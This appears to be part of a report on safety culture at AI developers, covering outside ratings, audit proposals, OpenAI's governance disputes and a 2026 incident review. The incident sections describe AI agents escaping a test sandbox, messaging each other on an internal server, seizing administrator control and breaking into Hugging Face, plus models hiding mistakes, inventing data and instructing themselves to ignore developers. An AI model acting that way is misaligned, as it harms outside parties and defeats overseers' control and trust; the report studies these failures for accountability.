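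The main weakness of this method, as the xAI result shows, is that the scores measure espoused values and leave out promotions and budgets, from which Westrum expected staff to learn what leaders want. The scorers applied their criteria to the company's document. xAI got 50% for tone partly because it wrote that it "seriously considers safety and security" and warned that AI could help people make weapons. It got 50% for risk culture partly because it said it might survey employees about future developments in AI, and 75% for speak-up culture because it promised to protect whistleblowers. But Stelling and colleagues also point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although it had committed to share evaluation results.

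Low scores can mislead too. Google DeepMind got 0% for speak-up culture because its framework has no reporting procedure. But the company presents the framework as an addition to Google's existing safety practices, so another document could contain one. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, covered all public documents. The researchers limited the later study to frameworks because large companies publish more, and because a research paper may describe something a company did once and then dropped. Those are good reasons to compare only frameworks, but the narrower scope makes the 0% weak evidence about how Google DeepMind treats its staff.

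The scores also depend on how willing companies are to make commitments in writing. California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, which gives lawyers a reason to replace "will" with "may". Public rankings encourage bigger promises, especially from companies that don't expect to have to keep them soon. The top scorers for risk culture and speak-up culture include NVIDIA and the Emirati technology company G42, neither of which is among the five companies that SaferAI counts as leading in model capabilities. They may have better ideas, or they may face less pressure to act on what they write. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which it discloses in the paper.

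Other parts of the governance score are probably more useful for judging culture than the three culture criteria. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to release a model, but seven scored 10% or less for having people who can challenge management about risk. The frameworks are therefore much clearer about how decisions are made than about who may object to them. None of the twelve committed to letting outside evaluators write up their findings without interference, which is directly relevant to how companies treat bad news from people they don't employ.

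Documents are also useful for tracking change, since anyone can compare two versions of a promise. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outside teams test its safeguards. It also went from saying it would notify law enforcement "immediately" in some cases to saying it "may" do so. Stelling and colleagues accept that new wording may not change what a company does. But when a company weakens a promise without giving a reason, outsiders can't tell whether it has learned something or just wants more freedom.

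### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses a wider range of evidence. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. The fourth edition, published in July 2026, assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected company documents, research papers, test results and news reports up to 3 June 2026. They also surveyed the companies, asking more questions about whistleblowing policies than about any other topic. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered the survey. xAI did not, for the first time since the index began.

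Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the domains closest to their own field. They gave each company one letter grade per domain, based on an absolute standard, and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the letters to numbers and averaged them, first across reviewers and then across domains.

The governance and accountability domain has four indicators. One covers the company's legal structure and whether it gives safety priority over profit. Another covers how much of its whistleblowing policy the company has published, and a third covers the quality of that policy. The last, reporting culture, covers whether employees feel they can safely report concerns about AI. The evidence for it includes leaders' behaviour, past incidents and third-party findings.

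| Developer | Governance and accountability | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| Z.ai | F | D- |
| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Reviewers graded the domain as a whole rather than culture separately, and their individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell how much these grades reflect culture. A reviewer might have given Anthropic a B mainly for the trust that helps choose its directors, or mainly for how it treats staff who object.

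The written comments are more informative, particularly on Meta. SaferAI gave Meta 0% for speak-up culture because its safety framework contained nothing on the subject. The Future of Life Institute looked beyond the framework and found whistleblowing policies of reasonable quality, but concluded that Meta had undermined them by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticism of the company, and by suppressing dissent in other ways. Someone who read only the framework would think Meta had no such policies, and even someone who found them would think employees could speak freely. Only the evidence of what Meta did comes close to answering the first of the five questions.

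The institute also could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release independently of the executives. It urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. SaferAI had given OpenAI 90% for having this group as an advisory committee but only 50% for having people who can challenge management, noting that leaders may decide without the group. Both assessments are reasonable, because a committee of experts without a veto can improve a decision but offers little protection once leaders have made up their minds.

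The index has limitations, several of which the institute acknowledges. The institute can't verify companies' official reports, so it has to assume they are truthful. It often can't tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. xAI, for example, fell from fourth place to seventh and from a D to an F between the winter and summer editions, but it had also stopped answering the survey, which may explain some of the fall. The institute also acknowledges that it may undervalue safety culture because it prefers practices it can document.

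Past incidents are also hard to interpret as evidence of reporting culture. A company can have many public disputes because its employees feel able to speak, and reviewers could easily give it a lower rating for those disputes.

The two ratings are not fully independent. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the domain on safety frameworks, though the institute's own reviewers chose the grades. The index also reflects the institute's views about what companies should do, and a company could disagree with some of these and still listen carefully to its testers. For example, one indicator in the domain on information sharing is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable.

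### What safety staff tell interviewers

SaferAI's team read documents, and the institute sent its survey to companies, which presumably gave official answers. Neither rating is based on conversations with employees about their daily work. Interviews can get closer to the basic assumptions Schein describes.

*Organization Matters* (2025) is a study of red-teamers, people who deliberately attack an AI system to find out how it fails. The researchers held semi-structured interviews with 17 red-teamers from various organisations, working from a list of topics but letting each conversation follow what the interviewee thought was important. They analysed the answers qualitatively, looking for problems in red-teaming techniques and in how organisations run red-teaming.

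Some subtle harms to vulnerable users became visible only after release, and testers lacked methods that began with the users. Red-teamers who were themselves vulnerable could also be marginalised. The researchers traced these problems partly to resistance and inertia in the organisations, and recommended red-teaming throughout development and more research with users.

The recommendation about timing resembles Mark Chen's case for involving OpenAI's safety engineers earlier. A red-teamer who joins a project at the start also needs much less formal authority, because nobody has to postpone a launch to act on what she finds.

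Resistance and inertia sound more like Westrum's bureaucratic type than his pathological one. But a study of 17 people across various organisations can't show what any one company is like. It is more useful as a guide to what to look for inside a developer, such as when testers join a project and whose findings count.

Older studies are historical background, since they mostly concern the ethics of ordinary products, such as bias, and came before safety frameworks were common. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) used ethnographic research on people responsible for ethics at technology companies to describe a Silicon Valley outlook in which technology can solve most problems, talented people deserve to be in charge and the market sets the limits of what is possible. Assumptions like these are hard to find in policy documents because hardly anyone who holds them would think to defend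 them.

For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed people in industry who worked on responsible AI. They found that organisations commonly acted after outside pressure, such as bad publicity, which resembles the reactive step of the maturity ladder. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes obstacles closer to those that safety staff might face now. Ethics workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and their results were hard to express in the metrics that determined rewards. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. Raising problems was personally risky, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds.

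Outsiders can easily miss the effects of a reorganisation. A company can move a safety team to another department without dismissing anyone or changing its framework. But a tester on that team may lose contact with the only product manager who took her calls, and with it an informal way to report bad news.

Interviewees choose whether to take part, and nobody knows which way this biases the results. Unhappy employees may be more willing to talk, but those with the most serious complaints may also be the most afraid of being recognised, or may have signed agreements that stop them from talking. A study that recruits through the researchers' own contacts can miss whole departments. Schein's point that executives, engineers and operators have separate cultures also applies, since a safety researcher can describe how it felt when a launch went ahead against her advice but may not know why the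 executives approved it.

Interviewers can reduce these problems by asking about events as well as feelings. Asking "What happened the last time you asked for more testing time?" produces dates and names that someone else can confirm or dispute, whereas "Do managers listen?" invites an opinion about the whole company. To check the answer, the interviewer needs access to that other person and usually to documents, and a company has little reason to give that access to an academic who wants to publish.

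### What an auditor could check

Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 that independent auditors should verify developers' safety claims and judge their practices against relevant standards. They argue that publishing more documents isn't enough, because many of the important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. The auditors would read governance records, interview staff, and examine the internals of models, how the company trains them and how it uses its computing power. How much access they get would depend on the scope of the audit and how confident they need to be in their conclusions.

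The paper divides that confidence into four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. The first level matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. It recommends that the companies closest to the state of the art move soon to the second level, where auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole organisation. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level. According to the paper, the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

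An audit of the hypothetical developer that built Heron could reveal things that no framework contains. Heron's testers had asked for three more weeks when the launch was two weeks away. The auditor could first check the records to see how much computing power the testers requested and how much they got. She could then find out who turned down the extra time and whether the Safety Advisory Group knew that the tests were incomplete when it read the results. If the framework promised thorough testing, she would have direct evidence of whether the developer kept that promise when it conflicted with the launch date.

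An auditor could address self-selection by choosing interviewees from a full staff list, including testers, researchers who had judged an alert false, and people who never complained about anything. If a tester said that her manager had ignored a warning, the auditor could read the message and ask the manager what he did next. A journalist or academic might have to rely on the tester's account alone.

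The biggest advantage of an audit may be that the auditor can count safety concerns that outsiders never hear about. The public learns of a few disputes, usually the worst ones or those involving people willing to lose their jobs. An auditor could take all the safety concerns that staff raised in a year and measure how long each took to get an answer, how many led to a change, and whether the people who raised them were later more likely to leave or miss a promotion than colleagues in similar jobs. This would answer the first of the five questions far better than a list of famous resignations. It would still omit concerns that people kept to themselves, so the auditor would have to ask about those in interviews.

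Whether she could do any of this would depend on the company. Brundage and colleagues describe today's outside assessments as mostly based on public information and products. When developers give assessors more access, they usually negotiate private contracts and can influence the timing, the scope and what gets published. A developer could let auditors study a model in detail while withholding its executives' messages, and the report might be accurate but useless for judging the developer's culture.

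The outside reviews that AI developers promise can be narrow in scope. In the version of its policy that SaferAI scored, Anthropic committed to third-party reviews about once a year, which is more than most developers offered. But these reviews were to cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the required report had reached the chief executive without considering whether its author had felt free to write what she thought. INSAG warned the nuclear industry about staff who follow good procedures mechanically, and such staff would pass an audit that checked only procedures.

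The auditing proposal warns that audits could turn into box-ticking. It proposes that auditors choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's, and that they disclose financial ties. It also calls for waiting periods for people who move between auditing firms and AI companies, standard contract terms to stop developers shopping for a friendly auditor, and research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. A separate non-profit body, with standards approved by the government, would check the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. These rules would help auditors stay independent, but employees who fear their managers may still doubt that what they say will stay confidential, and managers can coach staff before the auditor arrives.

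The public might not learn much even from a frank audit. Brundage and colleagues would let companies and auditors publish shortened or redacted reports, while boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full version. This is reasonable, since a full report could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. But executives the auditor criticised may then have some influence over how much of that criticism people outside the company can read.

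## OpenAI, 2023 to early 2026: disbanded teams and exit agreements

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has put some of the company's internal disputes on the public record. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival developer, xAI, accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich insiders. In spring 2026, former directors, executives and safety staff told a jury in Oakland, California, how the company had worked. Musk's lawyers had an interest in presenting critical witnesses, but the witnesses testified under oath and OpenAI could challenge their accounts. The jury ruled against Musk on 18 May, Fortune reported. His case was about OpenAI's duties as a charity, so the verdict doesn't settle whether employees could raise a safety concern and be heard.

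### The board removes Sam Altman

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI's business and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors owed their duty to the company's mission, not to shareholders. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had joined the board in 2018, testified that she had expected this structure to withstand investor pressure. The structure worked only if executives kept the board informed, and she and other directors came to doubt that they could trust what Altman told them, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

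Some of the doubts came from senior staff. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" (quoted in Value the Markets, *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*).

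More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter calling for Altman's return, though not all of them signed because they trusted him. According to Sarkari Forms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury she had signed because she feared that employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. On 21 November, the board agreed to rehire Altman. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss him, said he regretted it. He and McCauley left the board.

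OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review these events. The firm interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI released in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their powers but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the decision to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the board had acted hastily, without conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. OpenAI did not publish the full report, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). Altman told the court in 2026 that there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

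If the summary is right, the directors did not act to stop a dangerous product. The crisis still matters for safety, because directors who can't rely on the chief executive's word can't judge whether a launch is safe. The board's legal power also gave it little control once most of the staff were ready to leave, and any later director who thought about overruling Altman would have had that in mind. Campbell was also concerned that the new directors had less safety experience than their predecessors.

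### Superalignment and the promised computing power

Four months before the crisis, OpenAI had set up a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) admitted that the company had no solution to this problem and set a goal of solving it within four years. It promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". ("Compute" means computing power, which in practice means time on specialised chips.)

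Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got close to that share (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024). The team received a much smaller amount through the company's normal budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between reviews, but managers routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's questions.

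The promise was vague enough to make a breach hard to prove. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. If OpenAI had secured 10,000 chips by July 2023, the promise might have meant 2,000 chips for all four years, 500 chips for all four years (5% a year, adding up to 20%), or 100 or 200 chips for three years and most of the total in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing by May 2024 and still been on schedule. The company had also promised the computing power to the problem rather than to the team, and expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted other teams' work.

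These readings might excuse a slow start, but they don't explain why managers kept refusing requests from a team that was using so little. A safety team can't enforce a promise that nobody has defined, so the team depended on a powerful person to argue for it. Kahn's sources said Sutskever had been that person, but he never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement. Five sources said the shortage became worse after the board crisis, while another said the team had faced it from the beginning. If the five are right, the team may have been penalized for its leader's part in the failed attempt to remove the chief executive, whereas the other account would mean the team was a low priority even when Sutskever was there to defend it.

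Sutskever announced his departure in May 2024, saying he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. Leike resigned within days and was much more critical. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with the leadership about priorities (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other parts of the company.

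Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and set out a different approach. They wanted rigorous testing of the models under development, with quick feedback, and put less weight on theories about how to make future models safe. This is a serious position, because researchers can learn things from a real model that they can't learn by reasoning about one that doesn't exist yet. But OpenAI had set up Superalignment because it expected its existing methods to fail on much more capable systems. If its leaders no longer expected this, they could have said so while the team was still requesting chips.

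### The exit agreements

In the same week, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI gave departing employees an exit agreement that banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the ban existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement after signing, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned by working there. Equity made up much of an employee's pay, and this stake was likely to be worth millions of dollars. The software developer Simon Willison reproduces the passage that describes these terms.

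Suppose a tester thinks OpenAI has launched a model recklessly, and she has $2 million in vested equity. She may lose her job if she criticises the launch while she works there, or the equity if she criticises it after leaving. If she signs the exit agreement and says nothing, outsiders can't tell her from a colleague who left happy. The agreements therefore suppressed particular complaints and also made the silence of former employees useless as evidence that nothing was wrong.

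Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI since 2022, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost trust in its leaders' ability to handle very capable AI responsibly. He refused to sign the exit agreement, although the equity at stake made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He could therefore describe terms that people who had signed could not mention, and he gave details to Piper.

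Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. In a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said he hadn't known about the provision and should have. Piper then reported that Altman's signature was on documents giving the company broad powers over employees' equity. He may have signed them without reading closely, but that would still mean OpenAI had threatened its employees' savings for years without its chief executive noticing. The threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out, as long as employees believed it.

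OpenAI promised not to cancel vested equity under any circumstances. It also released former employees from agreements not to criticize the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them, according to *OpenAI Fallout*, a post on the forum LessWrong that cites Bloomberg. According to the post, probably not every former employee had received the release, and anyone still under the old terms would be unable to say so. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and others published a letter asking AI companies to let their employees warn the public about risks.

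### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

More people left that summer. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that OpenAI had once had about 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that about 16 of them remained in August 2024. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Kokotajlo described people "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products, and a chilling effect on those who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI. He also said that he could not speak for everyone who had left, and that some who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work. That last point supports OpenAI's account, and is more credible because it comes from a critic. OpenAI told Goldman it was proud of its record on safety and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

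OpenAI next disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for such systems. The team's senior adviser, Miles Brundage, who later led the proposal for independent audits of AI companies, resigned in October 2024. He wrote that he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. He thought it was reasonable for a company to limit some of what its researchers published, but OpenAI's limits had become too restrictive for him. He had also already told the executives and the board much of what he thought they needed to do.

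Brundage's most quoted judgement was that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this, and he distinguished being ready now from being on course to be ready in time. His farewell message was friendly, and he said OpenAI had offered to support his work outside the company. He told his colleagues that people usually overestimate the consequences of speaking up. That is evidence against the most negative view of the company, though a senior adviser with access to the board may have found it easier to speak than a junior tester would.

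OpenAI moved the team's economists under its new chief economist and spread the others across different teams. Campbell, a team member, testified that she could not find a job there that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do. About half the team left the company. OpenAI had offered people other jobs, but those who declined probably took much of the team's knowledge with them.

Some of AGI Readiness's projects went to a new team called Mission Alignment, led by Joshua Achiam. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had broken up the team, moved its seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". The reporter discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, but OpenAI confirmed the change. Particle.news' *OpenAI Disbands Mission Alignment Team, Elevates Josh Achiam to Chief Futurist* reports that OpenAI called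 the reorganisation routine and said the staff would do similar work elsewhere, without saying where.

How much this matters for safety depends on what the team did, and the descriptions differ. A TechCrunch report quoted by Ftrain says the team existed to explain OpenAI's mission to employees and the public. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* adds that it also checked whether the company's internal operations were consistent with that mission. If the team only handled communications, its loss would be little evidence of how carefully OpenAI tests its models. The loss would be more serious if the team was also supposed to tell managers when the company was drifting from its mission, though seven people without a formal say over releases could not have stopped much.

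The bigger problem is that some of the work had moved twice in about 16 months. When a company says that work continues in other teams, an outsider would want to know who does it now, how much time they have for it and whom they report to.

### What departures can prove

Former employees are not a random sample of the staff. People who are unhappy about safety are more likely to leave, so some would have complaints even about a fairly careful company. Current employees have biases too, so they can't serve as a neutral check on former ones. Achiam, for example, testified in 2026 that his equity was worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar's *Musk OpenAI lawsuit* (2026), though that doesn't make him wrong about OpenAI.

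Kokotajlo's figures imply that nearly half of the AGI safety staff left within months. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many other OpenAI researchers left over the same period, when rival companies were eager to hire them. The stated reasons also vary. Leike objected to the company's priorities, Kokotajlo had lost trust in its leaders, Brundage wanted to publish freely, and Sutskever expressed confidence in OpenAI as he left. These reasons may share a cause, but a list of departures isn't enough to establish one.

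Specific, checkable claims are better evidence than the number of resignations. Computing budgets and refused requests leave records, and several people gave Kahn consistent accounts of them. The exit agreements are even stronger evidence, because reporters saw the documents and Altman admitted that the provision existed.

The departures could also have changed OpenAI's culture, whatever caused them. Kokotajlo warned that what counts as a reasonable view inside a company depends on what most people there think. If the people most worried about AGI leave, those who share some of their concerns have fewer colleagues to support them in a meeting. The next launch may then meet less opposition, even if nobody has discouraged employees from objecting.

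### The evidence on the five questions

**What happened to those who raised a concern?** Superalignment's leaders asked for resources and were refused, which is closer to Westrum's neglected messenger than to the messenger whom leaders "shoot". The exit agreements were harsher because they attached a financial penalty to criticism. OpenAI created an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors in March 2024. Two months later, Kahn's sources would speak only anonymously because they feared for their jobs, their equity or both. Talking to a reporter is riskier than calling a hotline, so their fear doesn't show that the hotline failed, but it doesn't suggest much confidence in the company.

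**Who could stop work?** OpenAI had a Deployment Safety Board to evaluate models before release. Campbell testified that Microsoft deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before that board had evaluated the model, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). Microsoft denied a similar allegation that Kokotajlo made in 2024, as Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted. If Campbell is right, OpenAI's reviewers could not stop a partner that already had the model. The safety committee of OpenAI's board of directors could later delay a release, but the real test of that power is whether the committee would use it on a launch that executives badly want.

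**What was done about known hazards before a failure?** OpenAI deserves credit for publicly identifying the control of very capable AI as an unsolved problem years before it expected to face the danger. It also proposed a remedy and set a deadline. But the team it chose as its main research bet on the problem lasted ten months and never received the resources its members expected.

After the board crisis, OpenAI commissioned an outside review, adopted new governance guidelines and strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy. The published summary of the review is mainly about whether Altman and the directors acted properly, and has much less on why senior staff felt they had to take complaints about the chief executive to the board. OpenAI corrected the exit agreements quickly, for both former and future employees, but only after Vox published them.

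McCauley testified that Altman had not informed the board of the decision to launch ChatGPT, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Members of the Superalignment team knew they were short of computing power long before the public did. Platformer reported the end of Mission Alignment some weeks after it happened, and OpenAI confirmed it only then.

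## OpenAI in 2026: the Hugging Face attack and the dispute over iterative deployment

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the activity. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July. On 20 July it linked that activity to the attack, and the next day it told Hugging Face and the public.

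On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter post. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, published a separate investigation the same day. In July, OpenAI (2026) had described their task as assessing how the models behaved. The public depends mainly on OpenAI to learn what its staff saw and decided.

### What staff saw before the attack

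The first signs came two months earlier. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), an agent in a training run on 12 May left a note for other agents on an internal server that supplied software. By 26 May, some agents had also reached the internet during tasks for which OpenAI had blocked access. An internal team saw both kinds of activity at about that time. OpenAI's shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), does not name this team or explain what it did with the information.

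A stronger warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and found that the agents were using the software server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. The shorter post's timeline omits this alert, although it is the clearest case in which people knew the main facts and had a chance to act on them.

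The agents' target was inside the sandbox, and OpenAI's own network was not part of the test. But because the test rewarded agents for hacking, a responder who traced some hacking back to it could easily conclude that everything was working as intended.

On 4 July the agents overloaded the server and crashed it. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes the agents had used. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were exchanging messages again and were back on the internet.

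The July response was quick, but Westrum would call it a local fix. The responders repaired a broken server but left open why agents kept trying to get out of their tests. OpenAI wrote that the leaders in charge of the response were unaware of the message exchange and its significance. The responders of 27 June had found the exchange eight days earlier. There is no sign that anyone hid it. The information seems to have stayed with the people who found it, as often happens in Westrum's bureaucratic organisations.

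Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, is harsher. He reads the record as showing that a team repeatedly saw agents using a message board and decided not to interfere, stop work or tell anyone more senior. His reading fits the events of 27 June well, at least on the decision not to stop work. For May, it goes further than OpenAI's account, which allows that the team may have told someone who then did nothing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, also differs from OpenAI's report, dating the decision to let the test run to late May rather than a month later.

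Mowshowitz's more useful complaint is that OpenAI published none of its employees' reasoning. The on-call staff may have weighed the evidence carefully and reached the wrong conclusion, had many other alerts that day, or wanted to avoid delaying a test that colleagues were waiting for, and each of these would call for a different remedy.

### Why the safeguards did not cover the test

OpenAI deliberately ran the test without the instructions, filters and automatic reviews that surround its public products, because safeguards that make a model refuse to hack would lower its score below its actual ability. OpenAI later measured the effect of these protections and found that the setup used in ChatGPT can cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the test by a factor of more than 100.

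The need for an accurate score doesn't explain why nobody was monitoring these tests, though, because reading a model's reasoning needn't lower its score. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while it works. They covered many of the largest training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests.

OpenAI estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after the attack, when it knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and no one acted on the 27 June alert.

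All this seems to have rested on an assumption that danger begins when a model reaches the public. The Preparedness Framework reflected that assumption by requiring safeguards during development only for Critical models. An unreleased research model with strong hacking abilities could therefore have weaker safeguards than a public chatbot.

### What OpenAI changed

Besides the tighter network controls, OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for tool-using tests and reinforcement learning at Sol's level or above. For models in its newer and more capable Astra class, the rule covers all tool use. The company is also training models to stop and ask when a task is broken or impossible.

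The organisational changes address the failures of May and June more directly. OpenAI promised clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. The rule on restarts may be the most valuable. In July the tests resumed two days after responders found a compromised server, and someone who had to approve the restart would have had reason to ask whether anyone understood the cause.

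OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and moved staff to security and alignment. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. The company restarted it two days later, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. OpenAI attributed its stricter safeguards to both the attack and the abilities of the coming Astra models.

The safety requirements of 18 November went further and included safety cases. OpenAI also stopped relying on sandboxes alone. This was a bigger change than another repair because it abandoned the assumption that sandboxes were enough, which had made the July tests look safe.

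### How soon OpenAI told people

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack quickly, two days after noticing suspicious activity. But Hugging Face had already gone public, and Perrigo (2026) pointed out in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that OpenAI's staff had been unaware of the attack for several days. OpenAI titled its announcement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The security researcher Marcus Hutchins called it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*.

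OpenAI took longer to give details. Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided reporters' questions that week because the investigation was still going on. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, asked for complete records of what the models had done. OpenAI had not publicly agreed when Jacobs described the request in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. Five weeks is a reasonable time for a technical investigation of this size, but a summary by the company at fault is a poor substitute for the records.

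On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and a procedure for reporting future ones. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the procedure. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams then put it on one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to report a case publicly within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Cases that need a larger investigation, generally complex ones involving third parties, take longer. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to disclose an incident can appeal to senior leaders.

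These targets call for much faster disclosure than OpenAI's earlier practice. The oldest of the six incidents dated from the previous October, and the public learned of it about 11 months later. None of the six was nearly as serious as the Hugging Face attack. In one, models hid mistakes and invented missing data, and in another they left themselves instructions to ignore messages from developers.

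An incident involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, is a harder test of the new procedure. The access took place in June, OpenAI learned of it in August, and the Australian government heard on 10 September. The government therefore waited between seven and 28 US business days, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. Even the shortest possible wait is longer than the six-day target, and the longest is more than twice the 12-day target.

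But the targets might not have applied. The Medicare case involved a third party and could have gone on the slow track. The targets also concern reports to the public, whereas an affected government needs a private warning well before that. And they don't cover the time it takes to notice an incident, which in this case ran from June to August. So a company could meet both deadlines and still leave a victim uninformed for months.

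### Robinson's case against trial and error

On 3 October *The Atlantic* published David Robinson's essay *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led the writing of the safety reports that accompany major launches. He also helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the reports for 12 frontier models, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

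Robinson criticized iterative deployment, the practice of releasing a model and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear in use, though he accepted that OpenAI had thrived on it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that waiting for problems "guarantees periodic failures", which get bigger as the models become more capable. In passages reported by Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, he argued that current tests can't guarantee that a model will behave safely once it is in use. A failure could therefore eventually do more harm than any lesson from it is worth.

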